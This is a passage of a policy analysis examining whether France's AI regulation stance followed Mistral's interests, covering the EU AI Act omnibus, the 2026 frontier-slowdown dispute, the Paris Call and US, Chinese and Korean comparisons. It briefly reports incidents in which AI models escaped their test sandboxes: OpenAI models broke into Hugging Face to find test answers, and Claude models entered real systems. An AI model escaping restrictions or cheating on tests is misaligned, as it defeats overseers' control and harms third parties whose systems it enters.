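The omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as Mistral's chatbot. The draft that governments discussed in February included powers to demand information, inspect offices and impose daily penalties until a company complied.

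France reserved its position on all these articles and said it was still studying them. Concern about national powers is enough to explain this caution, although a government might also prefer a national regulator, which answers to national politics, as a way to shelter its champion. The Netherlands, Austria, Ireland and Poland had sharper objections, and none of them has a developer like Mistral. Austria, for instance, did not want an EU body to supervise systems that its police and courts use.

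Germany supported a role for the AI Office but wanted banks and insurers to stay with their existing supervisors. The final law leaves financial institutions, law enforcement, border management and the courts to national authorities.

### How closely the requests match Mistral's

Mistral published its own policy requests in a white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*. Most of the early chapters are about visas, research funding and the single market, and one measure is about simplifying digital law. Three of the requests in that measure are relevant to the omnibus.

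| Mistral's request | France | Germany | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the thresholds for systemic risk | Raise the figure to 10^26 | No request | Still 10^25 |
| Apply new rules only once standards and guidance exist | No request | Fixed delay of 12 months | Fixed dates |
| Remove overlaps between the AI Act and other laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act | Apply the Cyber Resilience Act on top of the AI Act | Let compliance with other laws count | Relief for machinery, possible relief in other sectors |

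Mistral's position closely matches France's only on the threshold, and even there Mistral asked for a definition without naming a figure. The white paper cites publications from 2025, so it may have appeared after France sent its comments. Without an earlier document from the company, the match can't show who influenced whom.

Mistral and France took opposite positions on cybersecurity. Mistral listed the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, among the overlaps it wanted resolved, while France insisted that the law apply in addition to the AI Act. France also called for the new ban on systems designed to make child abuse material. It therefore did not oppose all regulation or take its positions from Mistral's list.

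The Commission's original plan for the high-risk rules was closer to Mistral's second request than either government's position was. Germany helped defeat it by insisting on fixed dates.

Taken together, the comments provide some evidence that Mistral's interests shaped one French request, and none that the request changed the law.

### Why the duties for the largest models survived

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies with high-risk systems how to comply were late. This reason did not apply to general-purpose models, whose providers had been able to rely on the Code since July 2025. Lawmakers also gave existing systems four more months to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content, whose code of practice was also late.

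Timing also worked against suspending the duties for model providers. The duties had applied since August 2025, so suspending them would have meant undoing a law in force. The main developers apart from Meta had promised to follow the Code, and companies that had already paid for compliance had less to gain from a suspension.

Governments were also in a hurry. Without a new law by 2 August 2026, the high-risk rules would have started on their original date, even if the standards weren't ready. Finland warned that new topics would push adoption closer to that deadline, and Denmark wanted the omnibus to remain mainly about the dates. A dispute over systemic risk could have blocked the delay that governments did agree on. France's partners could also easily answer its request by pointing out that the Commission can raise the threshold later without reopening the law.

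The balance of lobbying probably mattered as well. Thousands of manufacturers, banks and software companies faced the high-risk rules, and Germany's comments are full of their concerns. Only a few dozen companies provide general-purpose models, and just one large European developer was likely to gain much from a higher threshold. In 2023 the champions could present their problem as one for all of European industry, but by 2026 industry's main concern was the high-risk rules, and governments focused on those.

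These explanations are hard to separate, but late standards and the August deadline have the most direct support in the documents. This evidence suggests the duties survived mainly because they were already working and nobody needed to change them. That protects them less than a firm commitment to frontier safety would, and it might not hold if the Commission reviewed the threshold on its own.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

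The duties applied without penalties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and impose fines. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Mistral therefore still has some months to do so for Large 2, released in 2024, but Large 4, released in October 2026, had to comply from release.

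The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against any model provider by early December 2026. Four months is too short to call this leniency, since the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening a case under the EU's law on online platforms.

Mistral would be an awkward first target for the Commission to investigate. It signed the Code, which should mean lighter scrutiny, and it could contest whether its models pose systemic risk at all. The Commission would also be investigating a company that its own investment fund helped finance.

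## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier development

The AI Act requires developers to test and secure their most powerful models, but it doesn't limit how fast they build new ones. In 2026 the heads of the leading American developers began to argue that the pace of development was dangerous. Mistral publicly disagreed, and within days French and German officials had taken their own positions.

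### Mensch's accusation and the Evian summit

On 10 June 2026, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Arthur Mensch had accused his American competitors of a "marketing of fear". He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation only to stop others from catching up. He had made a similar argument to the National Assembly four weeks earlier.

Two days later, Anthropic took its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. President Trump's administration had issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using them, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The government was concerned about a potential security issue, which Anthropic did not believe warranted the measure. Foreign users lost access for about two weeks.

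The directive overshadowed the G7 summit of seven rich democracies that France hosted at Evian the following week. On 17 June Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He warned that American firms could lose value if they switched off access. He also called for international regulation and said several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards, as DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reported.

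The two requests are in some tension. Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist", but he thought it was good that US officials recognised the danger, and he wanted to keep advanced models away from authoritarian regimes. He therefore accepted that governments may restrict access to a dangerous model, but objected that France was among those shut out.

Neither request obviously served Mistral. A French developer can win customers when American models become unavailable, so a president acting only for the firm would have had little reason to plead for their return. Common standards were closer to what OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted, as he asked at the same lunch for an "international forum" to set globally accepted testing standards. Macron did promise more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, which suited Mistral.

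The cut-off gave French officials their own reason to protect a domestic developer, so a minister's defence of Mistral's interests after that date is weaker evidence of lobbying than the same words would have been in 2023.

### The call to slow down and the European replies

Incidents that summer also gave the American companies' warnings more substance. In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access got around the restriction and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing models, to find the answers to a test they were taking. The same month, according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic described three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during a test and entered an organisation's real systems.

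In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) describes the main proposals. Leading developers would voluntarily agree on safety standards, admit permanent independent evaluators to monitor compliance, and receive an antitrust waiver so that they could work on safety measures together. Altman and Elon Musk agreed that developers needed to pace themselves.

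Mistral replied on 15 September, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). The company said, "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position," and accused them of pushing for rules designed to favour themselves. It added that the risks had been clear for months.

Other European companies were just as suspicious. On 16 September, Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss maker of privacy software, called the American moves "totally self-serving". Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German developer, warned that "arbitrary thresholds" separating big developers from new entrants would discourage open innovation. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, thought the debate irrelevant to European firms because they had to catch up first.

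By 18 September two governments had joined the dispute. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Reuters that he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic given Europe's need for digital sovereignty.

These statements do not reject Amodei's essay outright. Lescure questioned the companies' motives but did not discuss whether a slower pace would be safer. The German ministry rejected a stop, although Amodei had asked for a slowdown. It based its objection on the sovereignty argument rather than on unfair competition. Only Lescure's words closely resemble Mistral's.

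The finance minister may have taken his argument from the company, in which the French state holds an indirect stake. The order of events fits that explanation, but by then much of the industry was making the same argument. So was David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who told technology companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". The argument also requires no knowledge of AI, so a finance minister could have thought of it on his own.

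On 16 September, the day after Mistral's statement, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a different position from the company and backed the idea of pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

### The capture charge and the American reply

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected that under Amodei's proposals a few large companies would decide for themselves what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and demand an exemption from competition law. He called this regulatory capture. The objection holds even if the dangers are real, because it concerns who defines and polices them.

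Lescure objected that a slowdown would freeze the ranking. That depends on who slows down. In a hypothetical example, the leading developer scores 100 on a capability scale and gains 10 points a month, while a follower scores 70 and gains 12.

| Who slows to half speed | Leader's monthly gain | Follower's monthly gain | Months until the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 12 | 15 |
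| Both | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Only the leader | 5 | 12 | 4.3 |

A general slowdown would double how long the leader stays ahead, while a slowdown for the leader alone would cut that time by more than two-thirds. Amodei addressed his proposals mainly to leading developers. If Mistral had been free to continue at full speed, it would have gained ground. Its complaint makes more sense if it expected voluntary standards to become rules for everyone, or a threshold to cover companies just behind the leaders.

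The example also assumes that the follower is improving faster than the leader. Mensch believes this about Mistral. On 29 September he told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that his next-generation model would close the gap "very significantly". If he is wrong and the follower gains only 8 points a month, it is falling further behind, and a general slowdown would help it by halving the rate at which the gap grows.

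The American companies have replies to the capture charge. Altman had said at Evian that technology companies should not be left in charge of AI safety, which partly answers Kersting's point about who decides. Amodei later proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models for themselves, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In his essay, he defended pursuing voluntary standards alongside laws, because laws take time and AI advances quickly.

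There is also a reasonable case for the antitrust waiver. Competitors who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel whatever their reasons, so even well-intentioned companies would want legal cover. OpenAI has also given something up. On 28 September it cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying the model did not meet its safety standards.

The capture charge is a strong objection to the arrangement Amodei proposed but a weak one to slowing down. A developer that picks its own evaluators is barely supervised, and an antitrust waiver could cover agreements that have little to do with safety. But a self-interested warning can still be correct, and Mistral has as much to gain from rejecting a slowdown as its rivals may have from proposing one. The cancelled release is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because OpenAI gave something up, though a company can withhold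 one model while it builds the next at full speed. The American companies could answer their critics more convincingly by accepting evaluators chosen by governments and a slowdown that binds only the leading developers.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took a position between the two camps. He wrote that it was time to accelerate but endorsed the independent evaluators. His company had been the victim of the July break-in, which gave him more reason than most to want oversight.

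### A missing signature and a Security Council meeting

Three days after Lescure's remark, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), supported by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. Germany signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was not on the list at launch, but cautioned that a missing signature is not the same as opposition to the principle.

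Germany's signature is consistent with its digital ministry's earlier statements, because a government can want tests without wanting slower development. The contrast with France fits the idea that national champions shape their governments' positions, since Germany's former contender no longer builds the largest models and France's was promising to catch up with the leaders. But Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign either, and France had planned its own diplomatic initiative for the same week.

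On 22 September Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. He also wanted countries to be able to audit models instead of relying on a few private companies, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

The UN Security Council met on AI the next day at the request of France, which held its presidency. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had called in Altman, Amodei and Delangue. Barrot explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for Le Grand Continent. He wrote that the summer's incidents had happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure, and that he considered models that act outside their designers' limits a real threat. He called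 the meeting the first step in an "irreversible" international effort at regulation.

This is a long way from the self-regulation France wanted for models in 2023. Barrot was describing dangers that arose in the developers' own tests, before any customer had chosen a use. It is less clear that he was going against Mistral, since all his examples were failures by American companies, and it does not hurt Mistral when a French minister holds OpenAI and Anthropic to account in New York. Six days later Mensch blamed the same companies, calling the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors".

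The concern went beyond speeches at the UN, and on 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*). But almost two years after the EU's deadline, the National Assembly had still not debated in full session the cybersecurity bill that French companies' security duties depended on.

### What the Paris Call contains

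On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced a joint declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories made commitments on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accountability for everyone involved in AI, and early warning of incidents. The table gives the main promises, with the qualifications in the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

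| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Developers support the evaluation of their models by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate", in proportion to the risk and in line with existing practice |
| Published results | Signatories publish their findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only findings that are not sensitive |
| Shutdown | Developers build mechanisms to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
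| Incident alerts | Companies and governments share timely information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage | No rule on who pays |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels for raising concerns | Concerns must rest on reasonable grounds |

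The signatories' by far firmest commitment is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. How much this adds depends on the country. The EU already has the AI Act and its Code of Practice, but where authorities have not set or recognised any standards, signatories have nothing to comply with. The commitment also leaves the standards to national authorities, whereas the governments behind the September call wanted to consider an international body.

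The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, so it applies before a model is released. It means less for open models, including many of Mistral's, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering a published model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and agreed to address it while preserving the benefits of open models. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs would all have wanted that reservation, so its inclusion doesn't show who asked for it.

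The declaration's signatories did not promise to slow down. It sets no compute threshold, deadline or penalty, and creates no body to check that signatories keep their word. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every developer would have to stop.

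CeSIA's criticism is correct, although diplomatic declarations are rarely enforceable. Most of the promises were also similar to those Mistral had made when it signed the Code of Practice in 2025. Signing the declaration required little new from the company, so it is weak evidence that Mistral has changed its mind.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia). The declaration stayed open for others to join. A day later, the Dutch government's list added the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted Sakana AI. The company may have withdrawn, or one of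 the lists may contain a mistake.

The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Trump had told the UN in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

| Country | September call, at launch | Paris Call, by 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Canada, Netherlands | Yes | Yes |
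| Germany | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom, Japan | No | Yes |
| United States, China | No | No |

France and Germany each signed the declaration that the other did not. Germany had requested independent evaluation seven weeks earlier, so its missing signature is not good evidence that it opposes such evaluation. France's absence in September is likewise weaker evidence of Mistral's influence than it first appears.

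Most of the companies on the list had been at the Evian summit in June. The heads of Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia attended, as did those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. This suggests that Macron was continuing the project for common standards he had announced in June, rather than starting a new one in November to answer Amodei.

Four civil society organisations also backed the Call, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and Nicolas Miailhe's AI Safety Connect. In 2023 both men had criticised the French position on foundation models in Le Monde. Their support suggests that people who care about safety saw value in the text, even if CeSIA wanted more.

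### Did France follow Mistral or move towards safety?

On one reading, France repeated its champion's position and then hosted a declaration mild enough for the champion to sign. Lescure's remark, the missing September signature and the gaps in the Paris Call all fit this reading. So does the public-private initiative for European research on "sovereign" AI, which the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced afterwards, on 2 December.

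The mildness of the declaration is weak evidence for this reading because it has several possible causes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also had to accept the wording, and the organisers may have hoped for an American signature. A phrase such as "consistent with existing practices" protects a company with elaborate testing arrangements at least as well as Mistral.

On the other reading, French policy moved towards safety in spite of Mistral. Macron asked for common rules a week after Mensch had mocked his rivals for wanting regulation. Barrot took the summer's incidents to the Security Council, and the French government endorsed outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms, neither of which it had asked for in the 2023 non-paper. These steps are real movement, but Mistral signed the same declaration as the government, which undercuts the claim that the two were in conflict. The declaration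 is also voluntary and carries no penalties, much like the codes of conduct that France preferred in 2023.

The two readings may describe different parts of the French state. Lescure is responsible for funding industry and Barrot for diplomacy, and they did not have to agree. Macron expressed both attitudes in one speech, calling for audits and promising that France would join the race.

On balance, France moved towards safety where doing so put little burden on Mistral. In these months, there is no example of France backing a measure that would have slowed the company or placed it under stricter duties. In February 2026, when safety and Mistral's interests conflicted, France had asked for a higher threshold for systemic-risk models. Still, France had just seen Washington cut off access, and it could have made the same choices without any input from Mensch.

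Several documents could separate these explanations:

- **Drafts of the Paris Call, with each participant's comments.** If French officials or Mistral added the qualifications on outside evaluation, the case for the champion's influence becomes much stronger. If American companies added them over French objections, it largely collapses.
- **French notes on the September call.** Officials may have declined because of the oversight body, because of Mistral or because Finland had got there first. The notes would also show whether they consulted the company.
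- **Mistral's letters to the Élysée and the finance ministry between June and November, and the briefing Lescure received before he spoke to Reuters.** A briefing that quotes Mistral's statement would be direct evidence, at least for one minister's remark.
- **France's instructions to its negotiators if the Commission reviews the 10^25 threshold.** Dropping the request for 10^26 would be the clearest sign that safety had come to outweigh the champion's interest.

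The Canadian draft lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need urgent results, while the French and Dutch drafts add verification. Canada appears to have posted its copy about an hour before the Élysée did, so someone may have added the word at the last moment. Amodei had asked for verification at the Security Council, but only the drafting record can show whether the addition came from Anthropic, a government or one of the researchers in the room.

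## Other countries: when governments follow their leading firms and when they do not

France's position on AI rules has mostly suited Mistral, but we can't easily separate the firm's influence from other causes by looking at one country. Firms in other countries vary in strength and in how close they are to the state. The United States has the world's leading developers and promotes them as a group, so when they disagree, it has to choose between them. China's best developers are some months behind the Americans. South Korea's are further behind, and their government openly supports them.

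If firms drive their governments' positions, a government should change its position when its firms change theirs. American developers changed theirs between 2022 and 2026, so the United States is the most useful comparison.

### Washington and OpenAI in 2022

In October 2022, while EU governments were still negotiating their position on the AI Act, the Biden administration sent its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) to the Commission and to selected officials in some EU capitals. Only four of its 24 points were about general-purpose AI. The administration objected that risk-management duties for every provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may not know how its customers use a system. It wanted the Act to separate the responsibilities of the company that makes a general-purpose system from those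 of companies that build high-risk products with it.

Most of the other points concerned issues such as police cooperation, source code and technical standards. One clause said that standards should strengthen the EU's "digital sovereignty". American officials saw this sovereignty argument, which later helped Mistral in Paris, as a trade problem. They asked the EU to delete or define the phrase so that standards would not needlessly exclude foreign products.

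OpenAI was making a similar case about general-purpose AI. According to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. They worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which contains the sentence "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." GPT-3 was the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI made three main requests:

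- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.
- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting a job description, should not count as high-risk.
- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment.

Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* found that the American non-paper repeated many of the ideas, and much of the wording, of feedback Washington had sent in March 2022, three months before OpenAI's first meeting with the Commission. The white paper reached Brussels about a month before the non-paper, but that timing is therefore weak evidence that a firm led its government. OpenAI may have spoken to American officials earlier, but they could also have heard the argument from other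 companies. Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied the EU to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to a risky task, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems.

The administration also had a diplomatic reason to comment. It said many of its points came out of its growing cooperation with the EU in the Trade and Technology Council, a joint forum on technology policy. CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence* noted that the forum's next meeting was due in Washington on 5 December.

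The US government got part of what it wanted from EU ministers. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) appeared on 24 October. Six weeks later, the ministers adopted a position that delayed obligations for general-purpose AI until the Commission had specified them. The US non-paper may have contributed, but some European governments had doubts of their own.

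OpenAI did well on its narrower requests. The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 left out the amendment it disliked, and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." That is fair for the amendment but not for the whole Act, because the same text created separate duties for foundation models, and the final law put the heaviest of these on developers like OpenAI. The company told Perrigo that it supported having the separate category.

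OpenAI was less consistent between the United States and Europe. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI could stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. One can favour licences for a few very powerful models and still object to a law that treats every general-purpose system as high-risk. But supporting a licensing law carried little risk for OpenAI because Congress was nowhere near passing one, whereas the EU's rules were close to becoming law.

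### The Trump administration and the Code of Practice

The Trump administration took up a similar complaint in 2025, this time about the Code of Practice, after Meta had already objected to it. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in February that the company would not sign the draft as it stood, according to Kroet. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had helped write the Act feared that American companies and the Trump administration would get the rules weakened.

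The American mission to the EU then wrote to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, first reported this on 25 April, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) followed a day later. Both said the mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* relied on Bloomberg's account but made the demand sound stronger, saying Washington had insisted that the Code be withdrawn. It also quoted the mission's description of the Code as "excessively burdensome".

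The Biden administration had called the AI Act's duties "very burdensome" in 2022. It agreed with the Trump administration on little else about AI, and in 2023 it ordered American developers to notify it of safety tests. Washington's objection to European duties on American developers therefore depends little on which party is in power. A shared interest in American exports explains this continuity better than ideology does. The companies' influence may also have contributed, since their interests did not change with the election either.

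The administration would probably have objected to the Code whatever Meta said, because it was attacking EU digital rules of every kind. But the letter came about two months after Meta's announcement, which is consistent with Meta having asked for help. Other American developers were less hostile. In May an EU official told Kroet that American companies were "very proactive" in the drafting and had not pulled back because of the change of government. Most of the large ones signed the final Code that summer, though Meta refused.

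Washington's position was therefore closest to that of the American company least willing to cooperate. Requesting specific changes would have served most of the companies better than opposing the draft, so Washington seems not to have been acting for the sector as a whole. The letter may still have helped all of them as a bargaining threat, since the experts were then preparing the final text.

The Commission published the Code in July with its safety chapter intact, although campaigners complained that American companies had weakened earlier drafts. The companies had little need of the letter to make their views heard. Civil society groups and small businesses mostly took part in the public workshops by upvoting questions with emojis, according to Kroet.

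The United States had also refused, along with Britain, to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The refusal is weak evidence of any company's influence. The declaration set out general aims and was not binding, so refusing to sign it removed no safety duty, and the three-week-old administration was already wary of international commitments on AI.

American pressure on EU rules continued in 2026, but some Americans opposed it. In April, US civil society groups asked the EU to "hold firm" against attempts to weaken its digital rules (EPIC, *Joint call*, 2026). They warned that the EU's own talk of simplifying its laws had given the US administration new arguments.

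### When American developers asked for rules

By the summer of 2026, some leading developers wanted binding rules at home. On 10 June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay contrasting the speed of AI progress with the slowness of politics. President Trump had already issued an executive order on AI, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to go further by making testing mandatory.

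Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. It would require developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research. Developers would also have to show how they had reduced those risks, publish what they found and answer to a government agency that could block or delay a model's release. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply only to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

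The compute figure is the same as the EU's, but because of the financial test, a small company could train a model with more than 10^25 operations and have no obligations. This weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but larger challengers may still suspect that it wanted to burden them. A company that had just raised €3 billion, as Mistral did that September, could soon be spending $1 billion a year on research.

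Two days after the essay, the administration's restriction on foreign users forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by the end of the month, executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. These executives now faced government interference even without a law.

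Washington did not follow the developers. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had shaped the administration's hands-off approach, told the companies to slow down on their own. He wanted product liability, under which courts make companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

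Liability has an advantage over approval because officials don't have to decide in advance which models are safe, but it works poorly for the dangers Anthropic listed. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible damage grows, and nobody can sue after a true catastrophe.

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found neither Trump nor Congress in a hurry to act. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that safety was the companies' responsibility. Johnson also wanted the heads of the developers to meet the president, possibly within a day, so the developers clearly had access, but it did not get them a law.

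Sacks had a more specific objection to a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress that autumn. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. France had made a similar argument about the EU's threshold in February. The objection is weaker if the bill kept the June proposal's financial test, since most start-ups would fall below it for years.

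The developers tried again in December. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that Amodei wanted independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

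This is the clearest case among these countries of a government refusing what its strongest companies asked for. Business may still have influenced Washington, though. Sacks was defending start-ups, whose founders and investors also lobby, and they may have been pleased by a decision that disappointed Anthropic. The administration also worried that China would catch up. Some of the executives now asking for rules had helped bring in the deregulation they came to regret, so the policy may have outlasted the support of its original backers.

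Congress had passed no federal law on frontier models by early December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes such a law as a stated goal of the government, partly to override the growing number of state laws. The think tank found that American state bills and foreign laws already share several requirements, including a written safety framework, public disclosure of it and risk assessment. A federal law could therefore strengthen safety rules, or weaken them if it overrode the state laws and put little in their place.

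### China and the defence of distillation

The Chinese case concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves computing power, which matters in China because American export controls limit access to advanced chips. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a model made by Alibaba. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

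These details come from a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters also reported that at talks in Chengdu, China, in July 2026, American officials complained that Chinese developers were collecting output from leading American models and said that some of this could be intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

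Both governments then made their dispute public. Later in July the United States threatened sanctions on Chinese companies, and China responded by accusing American companies of using Chinese examples to train their own models (The Straits Times, 2026, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*). On 8 September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The next day China's commerce ministry called the technique neutral and common, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

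The Chinese government's position suits Chinese developers, but it is unclear who influenced whom. The companies want to keep a cheap way of catching up. The government wants cheap AI for its factories and encourages distillation in its own documents, though Reuters found no instruction in them to distil American models. Either side could have reached this position out of its own interest. The agencies' phrase about government "awareness" does not settle this, because officials can know about a practice without having ordered it.

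The usual evidence of company influence is also harder to find in China. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes Chinese AI rules as the work of mid-level officials, academics, companies, start-ups and think tanks, despite the appearance of central control. When a company helps to write the first draft, there may be no earlier government position to compare with the company's request. China also has no public register of lobbying. The account of the Chengdu talks comes at least partly from the American side, because Reuters cited a US official for the Chinese reply.

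A case where the state's interests conflict with the companies' would be more informative. If Beijing punished a leading developer for distillation in exchange for access to chips, that would be evidence that the state can put other goals ahead of its champions. If a company made a written request before the talks and officials then used its wording, that would suggest the government was following the company.

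The talks did not change any safety rule, but they matter for rules that would slow or restrict the leading models. A trailing developer that can train on a leading model's answers needs less computing power to keep up, and it may copy the model's skills without its safeguards.

In this dispute, Washington took the American developers' side against foreign competitors in the same week that it turned down their request for rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had made accusations against Chinese developers similar to those of the agencies, which complained, among other things, that distillation broke the American companies' terms of use. Four days after the agencies published their advisory, Sacks told the same companies that they needed nobody's permission to slow down.

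### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect a year later. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the government wanted the act mainly to help the domestic AI industry grow, with basic safeguards added. South Korea was arguably the first country to put safety duties for frontier models into force, though the EU's duties had by then applied for more than five months.

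South Korea's science ministry presented draft detailed rules on 8 September 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* quotes the ministry's principle of "minimum necessary regulation". The safety duties require developers of what the ministry calls high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that this category covers systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train. The US International Trade Administration also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria, so a very large model might still be exempt.

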